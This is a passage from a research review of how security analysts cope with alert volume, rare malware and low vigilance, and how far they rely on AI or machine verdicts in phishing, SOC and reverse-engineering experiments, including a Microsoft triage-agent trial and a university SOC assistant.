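| Low-prevalence effect | People who rarely meet a target demand more evidence before reporting one, or stop looking sooner | Misses rise and false alarms fall when the malicious share drops, at a constant pace |
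| False-alarm effect | Analysts discount a source that has often been wrong | The same case gets a different verdict depending on which tool flagged it |

Surveys of the research divide the problem differently. In 2026, Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 119 publications on SOC alerts. They define alert fatigue by three quantities: the share of alerts that get no decision, the false positive rate and the accuracy lost over a shift. Their formula for the false positive rate counts benign alerts that the analyst called malicious, so a tool could raise thousands of false alarms without affecting the rate if analysts dismissed them all. They cite analysts' own impressions and practitioner reports for the loss of accuracy. They describe a 2025 survey by Tariq and colleagues as the closest to theirs, but that survey organises the research by how software and people share the work.

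The experiments below used emails, simulated network traffic or pictures, and the workplace evidence comes from SOCs. None of it comes from malware files.

### Too many cases for the time

Doubling the workload can halve the time people spend on each case without an obvious rise in errors. In *The Impact of Workload on Phishing Susceptibility*, Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues (2024) asked 26 people, mostly students, to play a temporary office worker organising an event. Participants handled 15 emails in one 15-minute session and 30 in another, with two phishing emails in each. Under the heavier load they spent half as long reading each email, but they weren't significantly more likely to click on the phishing links or attachments.

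This is weak evidence that overload is harmless. Each person saw only four phishing emails, and the busy session had a smaller share of them (7% against 13%), so rarity changed along with volume. The participants' main job was also to organise the event, whereas an analyst who halves the time on a file has less time for the judgement itself.

Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, asked participants to classify emails as legitimate or not. In one of their three experiments, a higher load made the task seem harder. In another, it lowered accuracy when half the emails were phishing. However, detection was close to chance throughout, so accuracy had little room to fall.

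### A 40-minute watch

In *Cyber Vigilance* (2016), Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues varied pace, rarity and time on task in one experiment. Their 24 volunteers, from a US Air Force base and the surrounding area, watched a display of internet addresses and port numbers. Each update added two new entries. If one of them matched an older entry in its column, the participant had three seconds to press a key. The display updated 8 or 16 times a minute, and 5% or 20% of the updates contained a match. Six people worked under each combination.

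| Updates a minute | Updates with a match | Matches detected, first 30 minutes | Matches detected, last 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5% | 93% | 75% |
| 8 | 20% | 92% | 80% |
| 16 | 5% | 60% | 44% |
| 16 | 20% | 77% | 78% |

Pace had the largest effect. Over the whole watch, participants detected 89% of matches at the slow pace and 66% at the fast one. This looks like overload, since they had to make the same comparisons in half the time. The researchers set the fast pace below 24 updates a minute because people in a pilot test couldn't do the task effectively at that rate.

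Average detection held at about 80% for half an hour and then dropped to 69%. It didn't decline in the group with fast updates and frequent matches. Sawyer and colleagues suggest that motivation kept performance up until participants' attention ran down. They recommend 30-minute shifts.

Rarity hardly mattered at the slow pace, where both groups detected an average of 89% of matches. At the fast pace, the group with rare matches detected 56% of them and the other group 77%. Extra time may therefore protect people from the effect of rarity, but with only six people per group, this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

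The decline is probably weaker in a review queue than in this task, because a deferred file waits until an analyst decides on it. A participant who looked away for three seconds missed the match and could not go back to it. Analysts also set their own pace and can take a break between files. At the 15 minutes per review assumed in the staffing example, an analyst would review two files in a 30-minute shift.

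The decline doesn't appear in every monitoring task either. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* notes that hundreds of laboratory studies have found it, sometimes within five minutes, but reports very little decline in its own task. Analysts who watch live alerts are probably more at risk than those who take programs apart. A team can check for the decline by plotting its analysts' accuracy on cases with known answers against the time since their last break. It should assign those cases in random order, because files that arrive at night may be harder.

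### When malware is rare

People miss a larger share of the things they search for when those things are rare. In laboratory searches, the miss rate can rise from 10% to between 30% and 40%, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Their meta-analysis combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which 1% to 30% of displays contained targets with one in which about half did. The tasks included finding letters among other letters and searching medical images or simulated baggage.

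Caruso and colleagues distinguish *sensitivity*, which is how well a person can tell targets from everything else, from the *decision threshold*, which is how much evidence the person demands before reporting a target. Both affect the miss rate. Rarity raised the threshold by a large amount, 1.8 on a standardised scale, but had no significant effect on sensitivity. The true shift is probably smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can be a sign that weak results went unpublished.

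Suppose an analyst misses 16% of malicious files and wrongly flags 16% of benign ones. In the standard model of such decisions, raising the threshold for flagging a file by half a standard deviation changes these rates to 31% and 7%, even though the analyst is no better or worse at telling the two kinds of file apart. In Gemini 3.1 Pro's daily queue of about 12 malicious files and 231 benign ones, the higher threshold would add about two misses and prevent about 21 false alarms.

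At the invented costs of 1,000 for a miss and 100 for a false alarm, that is a small saving. If a miss cost 2,000, it would be a loss. Raising the threshold can be reasonable when malware is rare, because an ambiguous file is then less likely to be malicious. It does harm when the threshold rises further than the costs justify, and a team can detect this only by measuring both misses and false alarms.

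### Rare attacks in email

The evidence from emails is mixed. *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) reports an experiment in which participants worked through 300 emails in a simulated clerical job. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, and accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate, so each halving of the rate reduced accuracy by about the same amount. But the experiment had only 33 participants, all students, according to Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology* (2019), and each participant in the 1% condition saw just three attacks.

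Sarno and Neider also found that rarity could hurt performance, but in their study it reduced sensitivity, an effect the meta-analysis did not find. Wei (2023), in *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, tried to replicate the effect with real emails and phishing rates of 1%, 3%, 5% and 20%. The groups did not differ significantly in sensitivity, threshold or misses.

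Sawyer and Hancock use the term "prevalence paradox" for their finding that as filters stop more attacks, people get worse at catching the rest. The number of missed attacks can still fall. For example, if a filter cuts the attacks in 1,000 emails from 200 to 10 and users' miss rate rises from 10% to 40%, the number missed falls from 20 to 4.

Deferral can make malware more common in the analyst's queue than in the intake, because a malware detector clears most of the harmless files, whereas a mail filter removes attacks and leaves the harmless messages. In the staffing example, malware made up 1% of the intake but 5.1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's queue. DeepSeek V4 Pro's queue was much longer and 0.8% malicious. A detector that defers too many benign files can therefore cause both overload and the low-prevalence effect.

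### Feedback can raise the threshold

In the meta-analysis, the threshold rose more when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that no target was there, so people learn not to expect one. Caruso and colleagues think that experiments with constant feedback may exaggerate the effect compared with workplaces, where people often learn the answer late or never.

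Without feedback, the threshold can move the other way. In some classification tasks, people who saw fewer and fewer examples of a category began to include borderline ones. A malware analyst who did this would raise more false alarms as malware became rarer. Analysts who rarely find out whether a cleared file was malicious might show a weak low-prevalence effect or its reverse.

Feedback is still useful, but giving it only on a queue of almost entirely benign files may train analysts to miss malware. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people became more willing to report targets after a short run of searches with frequent targets and feedback. A team could try the same by having analysts review a batch of old malicious files with feedback.

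Experience may offer little protection against the shift in threshold, which didn't differ significantly between novices and professionals (radiologists or transport security officers). But both groups searched pictures, so the result may not apply to analysts who can run a file to collect more evidence.

### Discounting an unreliable tool

Intrusion detection systems, which watch network traffic for attacks, often have false alarm rates above 95%, according to *Cry Wolf* (2020). This presumably means that fewer than 5% of their alarms are real, not that they flag 95% of harmless traffic. An analyst who has learned that most alarms are false may pay less attention to the next one.

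It is reasonable for analysts to give less weight to alarms from a tool that is usually wrong, because those alarms are weaker evidence. This can become a problem if they keep ignoring the tool after its makers have improved it, or dismiss an alarm that comes with unusually strong evidence. Ndichu and colleagues list "blanket suppression rules" among the ways analysts cope with poor alerts. Under such a rule, nobody sees that type of alert again, even when it is real.

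This effect is hard to separate from rarity, since a tool that raises many false alarms also fills the queue with harmless cases. *Cry Wolf* cites research in which rare events and frequent false alarms both reduced people's performance, but it found few quantitative experiments on security analysts. It provides a set of real alarms from a university and a platform for running such experiments.

*SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes a way to measure a SOC's performance by injecting simulated attacks. Its test compared two configurations that showed the same attack alerts, but one showed fewer false alerts. The researchers expected fewer false alerts to help analysts identify attacks, but not to help them investigate the attacks they found. Such an improvement would be useful to a SOC manager, but the test couldn't show what caused it, because removing false alerts has three effects at the same time.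 It gives analysts more time for each remaining alert, makes real attacks a larger share of what they see and improves the tool's record.

### What analysts report at work

Two interview studies seem to disagree about how much false alarms matter. One of them, *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), examined how SOC analysts see the alarms their tools produce. According to Ndichu and colleagues, the analysts believed that a steady stream of false positives made their decisions worse. Alahmadi and colleagues argue that easier-to-interpret alarms would reduce "alarm burnout" and help analysts react promptly. The study was qualitative, so the 99% in its title should not be read as a measured error rate.

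The practitioners interviewed for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji et al., 2019) did not see false positives as a main problem. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) treats this as an exception in the research on SOC work. It reports that the practitioners pointed instead to mismatches inside their organisations. For example, managers cared about metrics, while analysts cared about usable tools and practical constraints.

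Both findings can be true, partly because people count false positives differently. A scheduled vulnerability scan looks like an attack, so a tool that reports it has worked as designed even though nothing is wrong. Researchers call such an alarm a *benign trigger*. Moosmann and colleagues point out that Alahmadi and colleagues don't count benign triggers as false positives, and they cite other research in which benign triggers caused most alarms. Two analysts with identical queues could therefore disagree about whether false positives are a problem.

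False alarms can also be frequent without taking much time. A thousand alarms that an analyst can dismiss in five seconds each take 83 minutes, while 40 that need 15 minutes each take ten hours. In Moosmann and colleagues' SOC exercise, all 12 analysts correctly dismissed the scheduled scan. A SOC whose false alarms are mostly like that one may well have more serious problems than false alarms.

Management can influence how much harm false alarms do. Analysts judged by the number of alerts they close have little reason to spend an afternoon fixing a rule that produces false ones. They might then blame the metric rather than the alarms. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* names workload, poor support from management and the volume of false positives as joint causes of burnout. Neither interview study tested whether analysts missed more attacks when they received more false alarms.

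### How many alerts go unanswered

Current figures for alert volume mostly come from companies that sell products for handling alerts. *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, reports a survey of 1,450 security specialists that the detection company Vectra AI carried out in February 2026. Organisations received an average of nearly 3,000 alerts a day and left 63% of them unaddressed. Of the respondents, 71% said that on at least two days a week they put off important work to deal with alerts. Antipov notes that the figures are self-reported, not taken from system logs, and that Vectra AI has an interest in the result.

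Skipping an alert doesn't always mean missing an attack. If about 0.01% of alerts were linked to real attacks, as in the large SOC mentioned earlier, a team receiving 3,000 alerts a day would get a real one about every three days. If the team skipped 63% of alerts at random, it would skip about 63% of the real ones. If it skipped only the alerts its tools ranked lowest, the loss would depend on how often those tools rank an attack low. The survey's headline figure doesn't show how teams chose which alerts to skip, so a SOC that wants to know its own risk should investigate a random sample of the alerts it skipped.

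### An experiment on deferred files

None of these studies measured how malware analysts' accuracy changed with the number of deferred files they received, and there may be no such study. In the malware game, Aonzo and colleagues gave everybody the same 20 programs and one hour. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* describes a planned experiment under high alert volume with 25 students and 15 practitioners, but it will use SOC alerts.

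An experiment on malware files could separate all four effects:

1. Researchers collect files that a working detector has deferred, and specialists establish the true answers by analysing each file in depth.
2. Forty malware analysts each complete three sessions of three hours, on separate days and in random order. One session has 60 files, 3 of them malicious. Another has 120 files, 6 of them malicious. The last has 60 files, 12 of them malicious.
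3. The researchers compare the two sessions with 5% malware to measure the effect of volume, and the two sessions with 60 files to measure the effect of rarity.
4. They place the malicious files at random points in each session, so that a difference between early and late verdicts reveals a decline in attention.
5. Before the sessions, the analysts practise with two detectors, one usually right and the other usually wrong. During the sessions, each file carries the name of one of these detectors, chosen at random. If analysts judge the same file differently under the two names, they are discounting the unreliable one.

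The session with 3 malicious files would produce 120 verdicts on malware across the 40 analysts. If the verdicts were independent, that would be barely enough to distinguish a miss rate of 15% from one of 30%. Distinguishing 15% from 20% would take about 300 analysts. The sessions allow only three minutes per file, or 90 seconds in the busy one. At 15 minutes per file, even the 60-file session would last 15 hours. Cost may be one reason researchers use students and emails.

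The researchers should count unopened files separately from wrong verdicts, since an overloaded analyst may judge accurately but never reach the end of the queue. They should also withhold the correct answers until after the last session, because feedback after every file could itself raise the analysts' threshold.

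## Experiments on whether analysts follow a machine verdict

In the experiments so far, most participants judged cases without seeing a machine's verdict. The best test of whether a verdict helps or misleads analysts used phishing emails. Among professional analysts who saw a wrong verdict that a malicious email was harmless, 46% missed the attack, compared with 17% of those who saw no verdict. There seems to be no equivalent experiment on malware files.

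### Measuring reliance

An analyst who agrees with a machine may have followed it or may have reached the same answer alone. One way to tell the difference is to ask for a verdict first, then show the machine's verdict and let the analyst change their mind. Of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 worked this way. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for the usual measures:

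- The *agreement fraction* is the share of final decisions that match the machine's.
- The *switch fraction* is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the machine's answer.
- *Relative AI reliance* covers only cases where the person was wrong at first and the machine was right. It is the share of these in which the person switched.
- *Relative self-reliance* covers only cases where the person was right at first and the machine was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person didn't switch.

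Suppose two analysts each disagree with a detector on 20 of 100 files, and the detector is right about 12 of the 20. The first analyst switches to the detector's verdict on 9 of those 12 files and on 2 of the other 8. The second switches on 6 and 5. Both end up agreeing with the detector on 91 files and have a switch fraction of 55%, but the first has corrected nine mistakes and made two new ones, while the second has corrected six and made five. This difference appears only in the last two measures, the share of wrong verdicts corrected (0.75 for the first analyst and 0.50 for the second) and the share of correct verdicts kept (0.75 and 0.38).

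The 80 files on which each analyst and the detector agreed from the start don't count towards either ratio. Nobody can tell from such cases whether the person relied on the machine, as von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*. They used the ratios in a study where 46 lay people tried to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart with a model's advice. When the model's training data contained too many dengue cases, people were worse at judging when to rely on it. Many malware detectors also learn from data with far more malware than they will encounter in use, but it is unknown whether this affects analysts in the same way.

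If people give probabilities instead of verdicts, researchers can use the *weight of advice*, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far people shift their answer towards the machine's. An analyst who moves from 20% to 50% after seeing a machine score of 80% has moved half of the way, so the weight is 0.5.

Asking analysts for their own verdict before showing them the detector's may make them think harder about the case or defend their first answer. Analysts who see the detector's verdict as soon as they open a file don't commit to an answer first. Researchers can instead show the detector's verdict to one randomly chosen group and hide it from another, then compare the groups' answers separately for right and wrong verdicts. This measures how much the verdict changed the group's decisions, but it can't identify which analysts changed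 their minds.

Questionnaires about trust are a poor substitute for either method, because people sometimes rely on a system they distrust when they have no alternative. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 reviewed studies, so the literature on reliance contains little about professionals of any kind.

### Microsoft's phishing triage trial

The main exception in security is a trial by Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. It tested an AI agent that Microsoft sells for sorting emails that employees report as suspicious. Bono randomly divided 167 professional security analysts from outside the company into three groups:

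- The *Control* group (52 people) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The *Aware* group (56) saw the agent's verdict and a short justification for each email. The emails the agent had called malicious came first.
- The *Blind* group (59) saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group, but without the verdicts or any mention of AI.

The emails came from a random sample of 93 reported by Microsoft employees. Experts found that 11 were malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono added errors for analysts to follow or catch. To make a false negative, he changed the verdict on a malicious email to "not malicious" and attached a justification that fitted a harmless email of the same kind. For example, a message impersonating Microsoft 365 could get the justification for a genuine Microsoft 365 message.

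Each analyst judged 25 emails. The agent's verdict was right on 4 malicious and 19 harmless ones, and wrong on one of each. Bono told the Aware group that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its other verdicts were correct, which were its exact rates on these emails. The analysts could examine screenshots, the message text, links and attachments, but they had to choose between "malicious" and "not malicious" and couldn't go back.

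Participants earned four points for each malicious email they identified and one for each harmless email. Bono multiplied each person's percentile for accuracy by their percentile for speed and paid them according to how they ranked on the product. The top tenth received $85, the second tenth $70, the third $55, and everyone else who made an honest attempt $35.

| Agent's verdict | Emails per analyst | Aware analysts who gave the same answer | Control analysts who gave the same answer |
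|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 4 | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrong | 1 | 54% | 48% |
| Not malicious, correct | 19 | 86% | 65% |
| Not malicious, wrong | 1 | 46% | 17% |

Only the differences in the last two rows are statistically significant. When the "not malicious" verdict was wrong, 26 of 56 Aware analysts and 9 of 52 Control analysts missed the attack. Assuming the verdict never led anyone to the opposite answer, wrong "not malicious" verdicts misled about a third of the analysts who would otherwise have caught the attack, and correct ones persuaded about 60% of those who would otherwise have raised a false alarm.

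Overall, weighted by the number of emails in each row, the Aware group agreed with the agent 83% of the time. The Control group agreed with it 65% of the time, even though it had never seen the agent's verdicts. A manager who saw only the 83% figure couldn't tell how much of the agreement came from reliance on the agent, or whether that reliance did any harm.

### Fewer false alarms, but no fewer misses

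The same percentages give the average number of mistakes that each analyst made in a queue of 25 emails.

| Mistakes per analyst | Aware | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Misses when the agent was right | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Misses when the agent was wrong | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| False alarms when the agent was right | 2.66 | 6.65 |
| False alarms when the agent was wrong | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The verdicts cut false alarms by more than half, from about 7.1 to 3.2 per analyst. Misses stayed about the same, at 0.94 and 0.89, because the harm from the one wrong verdict offset the small benefit of the four correct ones. If the measured differences are accurate, showing the verdicts would reduce misses only if the agent caught more than about 83% of attacks. That figure is rough, since the benefit on correct malicious verdicts could be due to chance.

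Most of the Aware group's mistakes came from under-reliance. On average, an analyst rejected about three of the agent's 23 correct verdicts and accepted one of its two wrong ones. The group averaged 83% accuracy, but an analyst who copied the agent every time would have scored 92%. With the costs used earlier for malware (1,000 for a miss and 100 for a false alarm), copying would have cost 1,100 per queue, compared with about 1,260 for the Aware group and 1,600 for the Control group. The trial therefore gives little support for simply telling analysts to trust the machine less.

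Some of the over-reliance may have been sensible. The Aware analysts knew that about 1 in 20 "not malicious" verdicts was wrong. Under the scoring rule, calling an email malicious was the better choice only if it had more than a 20% chance of being malicious. To overrule the agent, they needed evidence strong enough to raise the odds of an attack almost fivefold, and looking for it took time. But 83% of the Control group caught the same kind of email, so the evidence was usually there.

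A detector defers a file when its confidence is low, so its tentative verdict on that file will be right less than 95% of the time. Analysts who know this may follow the verdict less often. Bono's agent gave a firm verdict on every email, so the trial didn't test whether they would.

### Where the productivity gain came from

Bono's main result is that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This figure assumes that people review only the emails the agent calls malicious and that the software closes the rest unseen. It also uses the original sample, in which 12% of emails were malicious and the agent made no mistakes. In that sample, an analyst who opens only malicious emails finds more than eight times as many per email opened as one who opens every email. The gain per minute is smaller because the Aware group spent longer on each malicious email.

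Bono estimates that 83% of the gain came from filtering the queue and 17% from seeing the verdicts and justifications. He calculated this by applying the same filter to the answers of the Blind group, which saw neither. If 20% of emails were malicious and only 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts were correct, the analysts would still find 3.1 times as many malicious emails per minute, with the same 83/17 split.

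But true positives per minute can overstate an agent's benefit, because the formula includes how often the agent's malicious verdicts are right but not how many attacks it misses. An agent that missed half of all attacks could score just as well. Bono separately reports that recall rose from 79% to 88% with a perfect agent. With an agent that caught 80% of attacks, recall was 70%, although the difference from the Control group wasn't significant after adjusting for analysts' experience.

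The trial also found a 77% improvement in accuracy, measured as a rise in F1 score from 0.53 to 0.93. This again assumes a perfect agent. If the agent never flags a harmless email and people see only what it flags, they can't raise a false alarm, so precision is 100% no matter how carefully they work.

### Weak points of the trial

Bono works for Microsoft and tested a Microsoft product. Random assignment and planted errors make such a trial harder to bias, and he published the unflattering 46% result. He reads it as support for the product's default setting, in which nobody reviews "not malicious" verdicts, since people tend to agree with them anyway. The result could equally support hiding the verdict from people who check those emails, because the Control group caught 83% of the attacks on which Aware analysts saw a wrong verdict.

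Each analyst saw only one planted error of each kind. That was enough to detect the large effect of wrong "not malicious" verdicts, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 12 to 46 percentage points. For wrong malicious verdicts, the interval is about −13 to 25 points. Bono concludes that analysts were not "rubber-stamping" malicious verdicts, but a substantial effect remains possible. The difference between the effects of the two kinds of error is also just short of significant in a rough calculation. In addition, the harmless emails chosen for the false alarms were unusually suspicious. Control analysts flagged 48% of them, compared with 35% of the other harmless emails.

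The order of the emails is a bigger problem. Aware analysts saw the email wrongly labelled "not malicious" among 19 harmless ones, after nearly all the real attacks. Control analysts saw the same kind of email in a random mix. A person who has just read ten harmless emails may expect another, so a low-prevalence effect could explain part of the 29-point difference. The Blind group, which saw emails in the same order as the Aware group but without the verdicts, would be the right comparison, but Bono reports the figures for planted errors only for Aware and Control.

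The order also weakens the evidence from timing. Aware analysts spent 53% longer on malicious emails than Control analysts did, and Bono takes this as a sign that they investigated the agent's warnings properly. But those emails came at the start of the Aware analysts' queue, when people are still learning the task and probably work more slowly.

The timing results also contain a labelling error. The paper gives the Aware group's average time as 2.8 seconds for a malicious email and 1.8 for a harmless one, but 50.5 seconds per email for the whole set, which can't be the average of the first two. The numbers fit if the first two are minutes per email and the last is minutes for the whole queue, because 5 malicious emails at 2.8 minutes each and 20 harmless ones at 1.8 take 50 minutes. The Control group's figures fit in the same way. If so, the analysts took about two minutes per email, close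 to the time a quick look at a malware file took in the study by Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues.

The planted errors may also have been easier or harder to catch than real ones. Bono planted them on emails that the agent had judged correctly, whereas an agent's real mistakes probably occur on unusual or well-made attacks, which people also find harder. He checked that the invented justifications didn't obviously contradict the emails, but a real agent's justification for a wrong verdict might contain a specific false claim that an analyst could check.

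### The Cloud Security Alliance study

A second large experiment used SOC alerts. In July and August 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry association, randomly assigned 148 people with SOC or incident-response experience to investigate two simulated cases with or without a tool from the company Dropzone AI. The report, *Beyond the Hype*, has the same title as the unrelated detector test by Bridges and Oesch. Dropzone AI is a corporate member of the Alliance and supported the project. The Alliance states that its own analysts handled the data and that the company had no influence on the content.

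One case was an alert about unauthorised access to files in Amazon's cloud storage. The other was a series of failed logins to a Microsoft account system, which suggested someone was trying stolen passwords. The group without the tool used ordinary security products from Amazon and Microsoft. Researchers scored the answers against ideal responses written by experts.

| | Storage alert | Failed logins |
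|---|---|---|
| Reduction in time with the tool | 45% | 61% |
| Accuracy gain in the Alliance's summary | 22% | 29% |
| Accuracy with and without the tool, in press coverage | 97% and 86% | 85% and 81% |

The accuracy figures in Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) amount to relative gains of only 13% and 5%, smaller than those Dropzone AI reports. Dropzone AI's figures probably differ because they measure something narrower, which it describes as accuracy "in identifying required actions". In both accounts, people did better and worked faster with the tool. The completeness of their investigations also fell less with the tool in the second case, by 16% compared with 29% without it.

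None of the published descriptions mentions the tool being wrong. In both cases, participants had to validate a malicious finding. If the tool was always right, a person who accepted its conclusion without reading would have scored well and couldn't be distinguished in the study from someone who worked carefully.

Virtualization Review argues that the gains came from efficiency rather than over-reliance, because both groups were equally confident, at 3.6 to 3.7 on a four-point scale. But people can be just as confident after accepting a wrong answer. The study is decent evidence that a good tool speeds up investigations of real attacks, but it doesn't show whether analysts would notice when the tool fails.

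### Language-model advice on security tasks

Analysts can also get advice by questioning a general chatbot. In *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025) compared eleven master's students who worked unaided with ten who could use any language model they liked. All had a background in security. The tasks covered phishing, passwords, suspicious logins, log files and defence strategies, and were about as hard as an entry-level professional exam.

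The largest gain was on a legitimate email, which 88% of the group with a model recognised as legitimate, compared with 18% of the unaided group. As in Microsoft's trial, the main benefit was fewer false alarms. The group with a model also ranked passwords more accurately and did well on questions of medium difficulty.

On some hard questions, the models seem to have led students to wrong answers. When matching defences with threats, students with a model often chose redundancy (keeping spare systems) against previously unknown software flaws, where it offers limited protection. Several also chose automated response or deception technology on a question whose correct answer was sharing information about threats. Pekaric and colleagues suggest that fluent answers can hide a lack of understanding and lead people to accept wrong advice.

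That explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't establish it. The students chose their own models and didn't always use them, and Pekaric and colleagues don't compare each wrong answer with what the model had suggested. Without that comparison, a wrong answer could mean that the student followed bad advice or ignored good advice. The groups were also small and met in separate sessions.

The same applies to the study's finding about *resilience*, a person's self-rated ability to recover from stress. Resilience correlated strongly with accuracy in the group with a model (0.86) and less strongly in the other group (0.49). Pekaric and colleagues propose adapting interfaces to people's resilience. But the ten scores had a standard deviation of only 0.88 on a scale from 6 to 30, so the correlation depends on tiny differences between a few people.

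*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) reports a larger controlled study, in which 58 people worked on phishing and intrusion detection. They made fewer errors with a language model's help and relied on it more when the task was complex. This is reasonable if the model remains accurate on complex cases, but if its accuracy falls, people will rely on it most where it is least accurate, as some of the students may have done.

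### Reverse engineers with a language model

*Decompiling the Synergy*, by Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), is the study whose working methods are closest to malware analysis. They recruited 24 experts and 24 novices to reverse-engineer two programs written for the study, a server and an encrypted file manager, neither of which was malware. Participants had to work out how someone could read a protected file and explain it in writing. They could read the code in a standard tool but couldn't run it. Each had a language model's help on one of the two programs, chosen at random.

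The researchers graded each explanation from 0 to 8 and divided the score by the time taken. On this measure, novices improved by about 98% with a model and reached the experts' level, but the experts didn't improve significantly. The experts spent much less time on four functions that implemented well-known algorithms, but much more on two custom ones. The participants used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so current ones might help experts more.

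Ten of the 48 explanations produced with a model contained at least one misunderstanding, the same number as without one. But three people with a model described a security flaw that didn't exist, and nobody without one did. In all three cases, the model had suggested a *buffer overflow*, an error that lets data spill into neighbouring memory, and the person had believed it. They spent at least 231% more time than average on the functions concerned.

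This shows that a false suggestion can mislead someone who has the code in front of them and plenty of time, but not how often that happens. Participants asked the models to look for flaws 34 times, and at least one expert noticed that a suggestion was false, but the researchers didn't count how many false suggestions people received and rejected. Both relative reliance measures require that kind of count.

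How people used the models mattered more than how much they used them. The ten best performers made about half as many queries per function as the ten worst, 1.7 against 3.4. Understanding was higher among people who read a model's summary of a function and then named it themselves, but there was no such link for names the model inserted automatically. Basque and colleagues think that choosing a name forces the analyst to commit to an idea of what the code does. This is a correlation, and better analysts may simply name more things. A malware team could easily test the idea by asking analysts for a one-line explanation before they accept a verdict.

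### Experiments with malware files

*REx86* (2025) describes a controlled study in which students in a malware course had three hours to work out the purpose of a malicious program written for the experiment. In the scenario, a government had banned all mention of small mammals, and the program planted pictures and writings about squirrels on a computer to incriminate its owner. One group had comments in the code from REx86, a language model trained to explain machine code. A second had comments from the same model without that training, and a third had no comments.

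The purpose was clear to 53% of the students with REx86, 31% with the untrained model and 33% with no model. The final analysis included only 43 students, and the differences could be due to chance. The researchers had excluded 17 others for poor work on earlier assignments, so weaker students, who might rely on the comments most, are under-represented. The students knew from the start that the program was malware, and nobody planted wrong comments, so the study measured how much the models helped students understand the program, not how much students relied on a verdict.

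Other recent work on reverse engineering addresses less directly whether analysts follow a machine verdict. In *BinXSight* (2026), 27 people rated machine-written summaries of programs for helpfulness, readability and similar qualities, but such ratings can't show what a reader would have decided after reading a wrong summary. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) reuses the results from Basque and colleagues as a standard for judging AI agents that work alone.

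The malware-sorting game by Aonzo and colleagues comes closest to testing reliance on machine verdicts about malware files, since it included two misleading sets of antivirus results. But players chose whether to look at the results, so those who looked may have differed from those who didn't. Two files are also too few to estimate a general rate.

A direct test could combine the files from such a game with the design of Microsoft's trial, using 112 analysts, half of whom would see a detector's verdicts. To measure the effect of wrong benign verdicts to within about ten percentage points, each analyst would need to judge four files that the detector had wrongly called benign. To keep the detector's benign verdicts 95% correct, each would also have to judge 76 files that it had correctly called benign. The 80 files would take each analyst three hours at 2.25 minutes per file, or 20 hours at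 the 15 minutes assumed for a full review. A large antivirus company could afford the three-hour version, but it would test only analysts' quick judgements.

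## How analysts use and override machine verdicts at work

Unlike in an experiment, nobody at work knows which machine verdicts are wrong when the analyst decides, and the analyst has to sign the report. The most detailed record of such decisions comes from a university SOC, where analysts closed 108 alerts with the help of a language model. They reused its text in 91% of cases but its verdict in only 67%. Whenever they changed a firm verdict, they chose a less severe one.

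That study and the others below concern SOC alerts or security tools in general. Only three incidents involve malware detection, and in each the software correctly detected the malware but the attack still went ahead.

### An assistant built inside a university SOC

Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, describe about 14 months of fieldwork in the SOC of a large university. Two doctoral students joined the SOC as Tier 1 analysts and worked regular shifts. Most of their colleagues were also students, working 10 to 20 hours a week. The researchers found that much of a shift went on copying values from one system into another, and only a small part on judging whether an attack was real. They built an assistant to take over the copying:

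1. The analyst gives the assistant a ticket number or pastes in an alert.
2. A language model running on the SOC's own hardware looks up the addresses involved, searches the network logs and identifies the device and its owner. It can read these systems but can't change anything in them.
3. The model drafts a report in the SOC's usual format, with the evidence, a verdict and a recommended action.
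4. The analyst can ask questions, request more searches or start again with different instructions, and then files whatever report they choose.

The researchers first used the assistant themselves, then offered it to experienced colleagues for the last four months. They compared the draft with the filed report for every ticket these colleagues ran through the assistant between 29 April and 31 July 2026. Six analysts took part, but three handled 100 of the 108 tickets.

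Analysts filed the draft's text essentially unchanged on 35 tickets, used part of it on 63 and wrote their own report on 10. They kept the recommended action on 74 tickets (69%) and the verdict on 72. The published counts imply this breakdown of the verdicts:

| Verdict in the draft | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
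| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |

The 67% figure makes analysts look more sceptical than they were, because it includes tickets where the assistant's draft was uncertain. An uncertain draft is in effect a deferral, which left the analyst with no verdict to follow. When the assistant gave a definite verdict, analysts agreed on 60 of 68 tickets, or 88%.

### What the analysts knew that the assistant didn't

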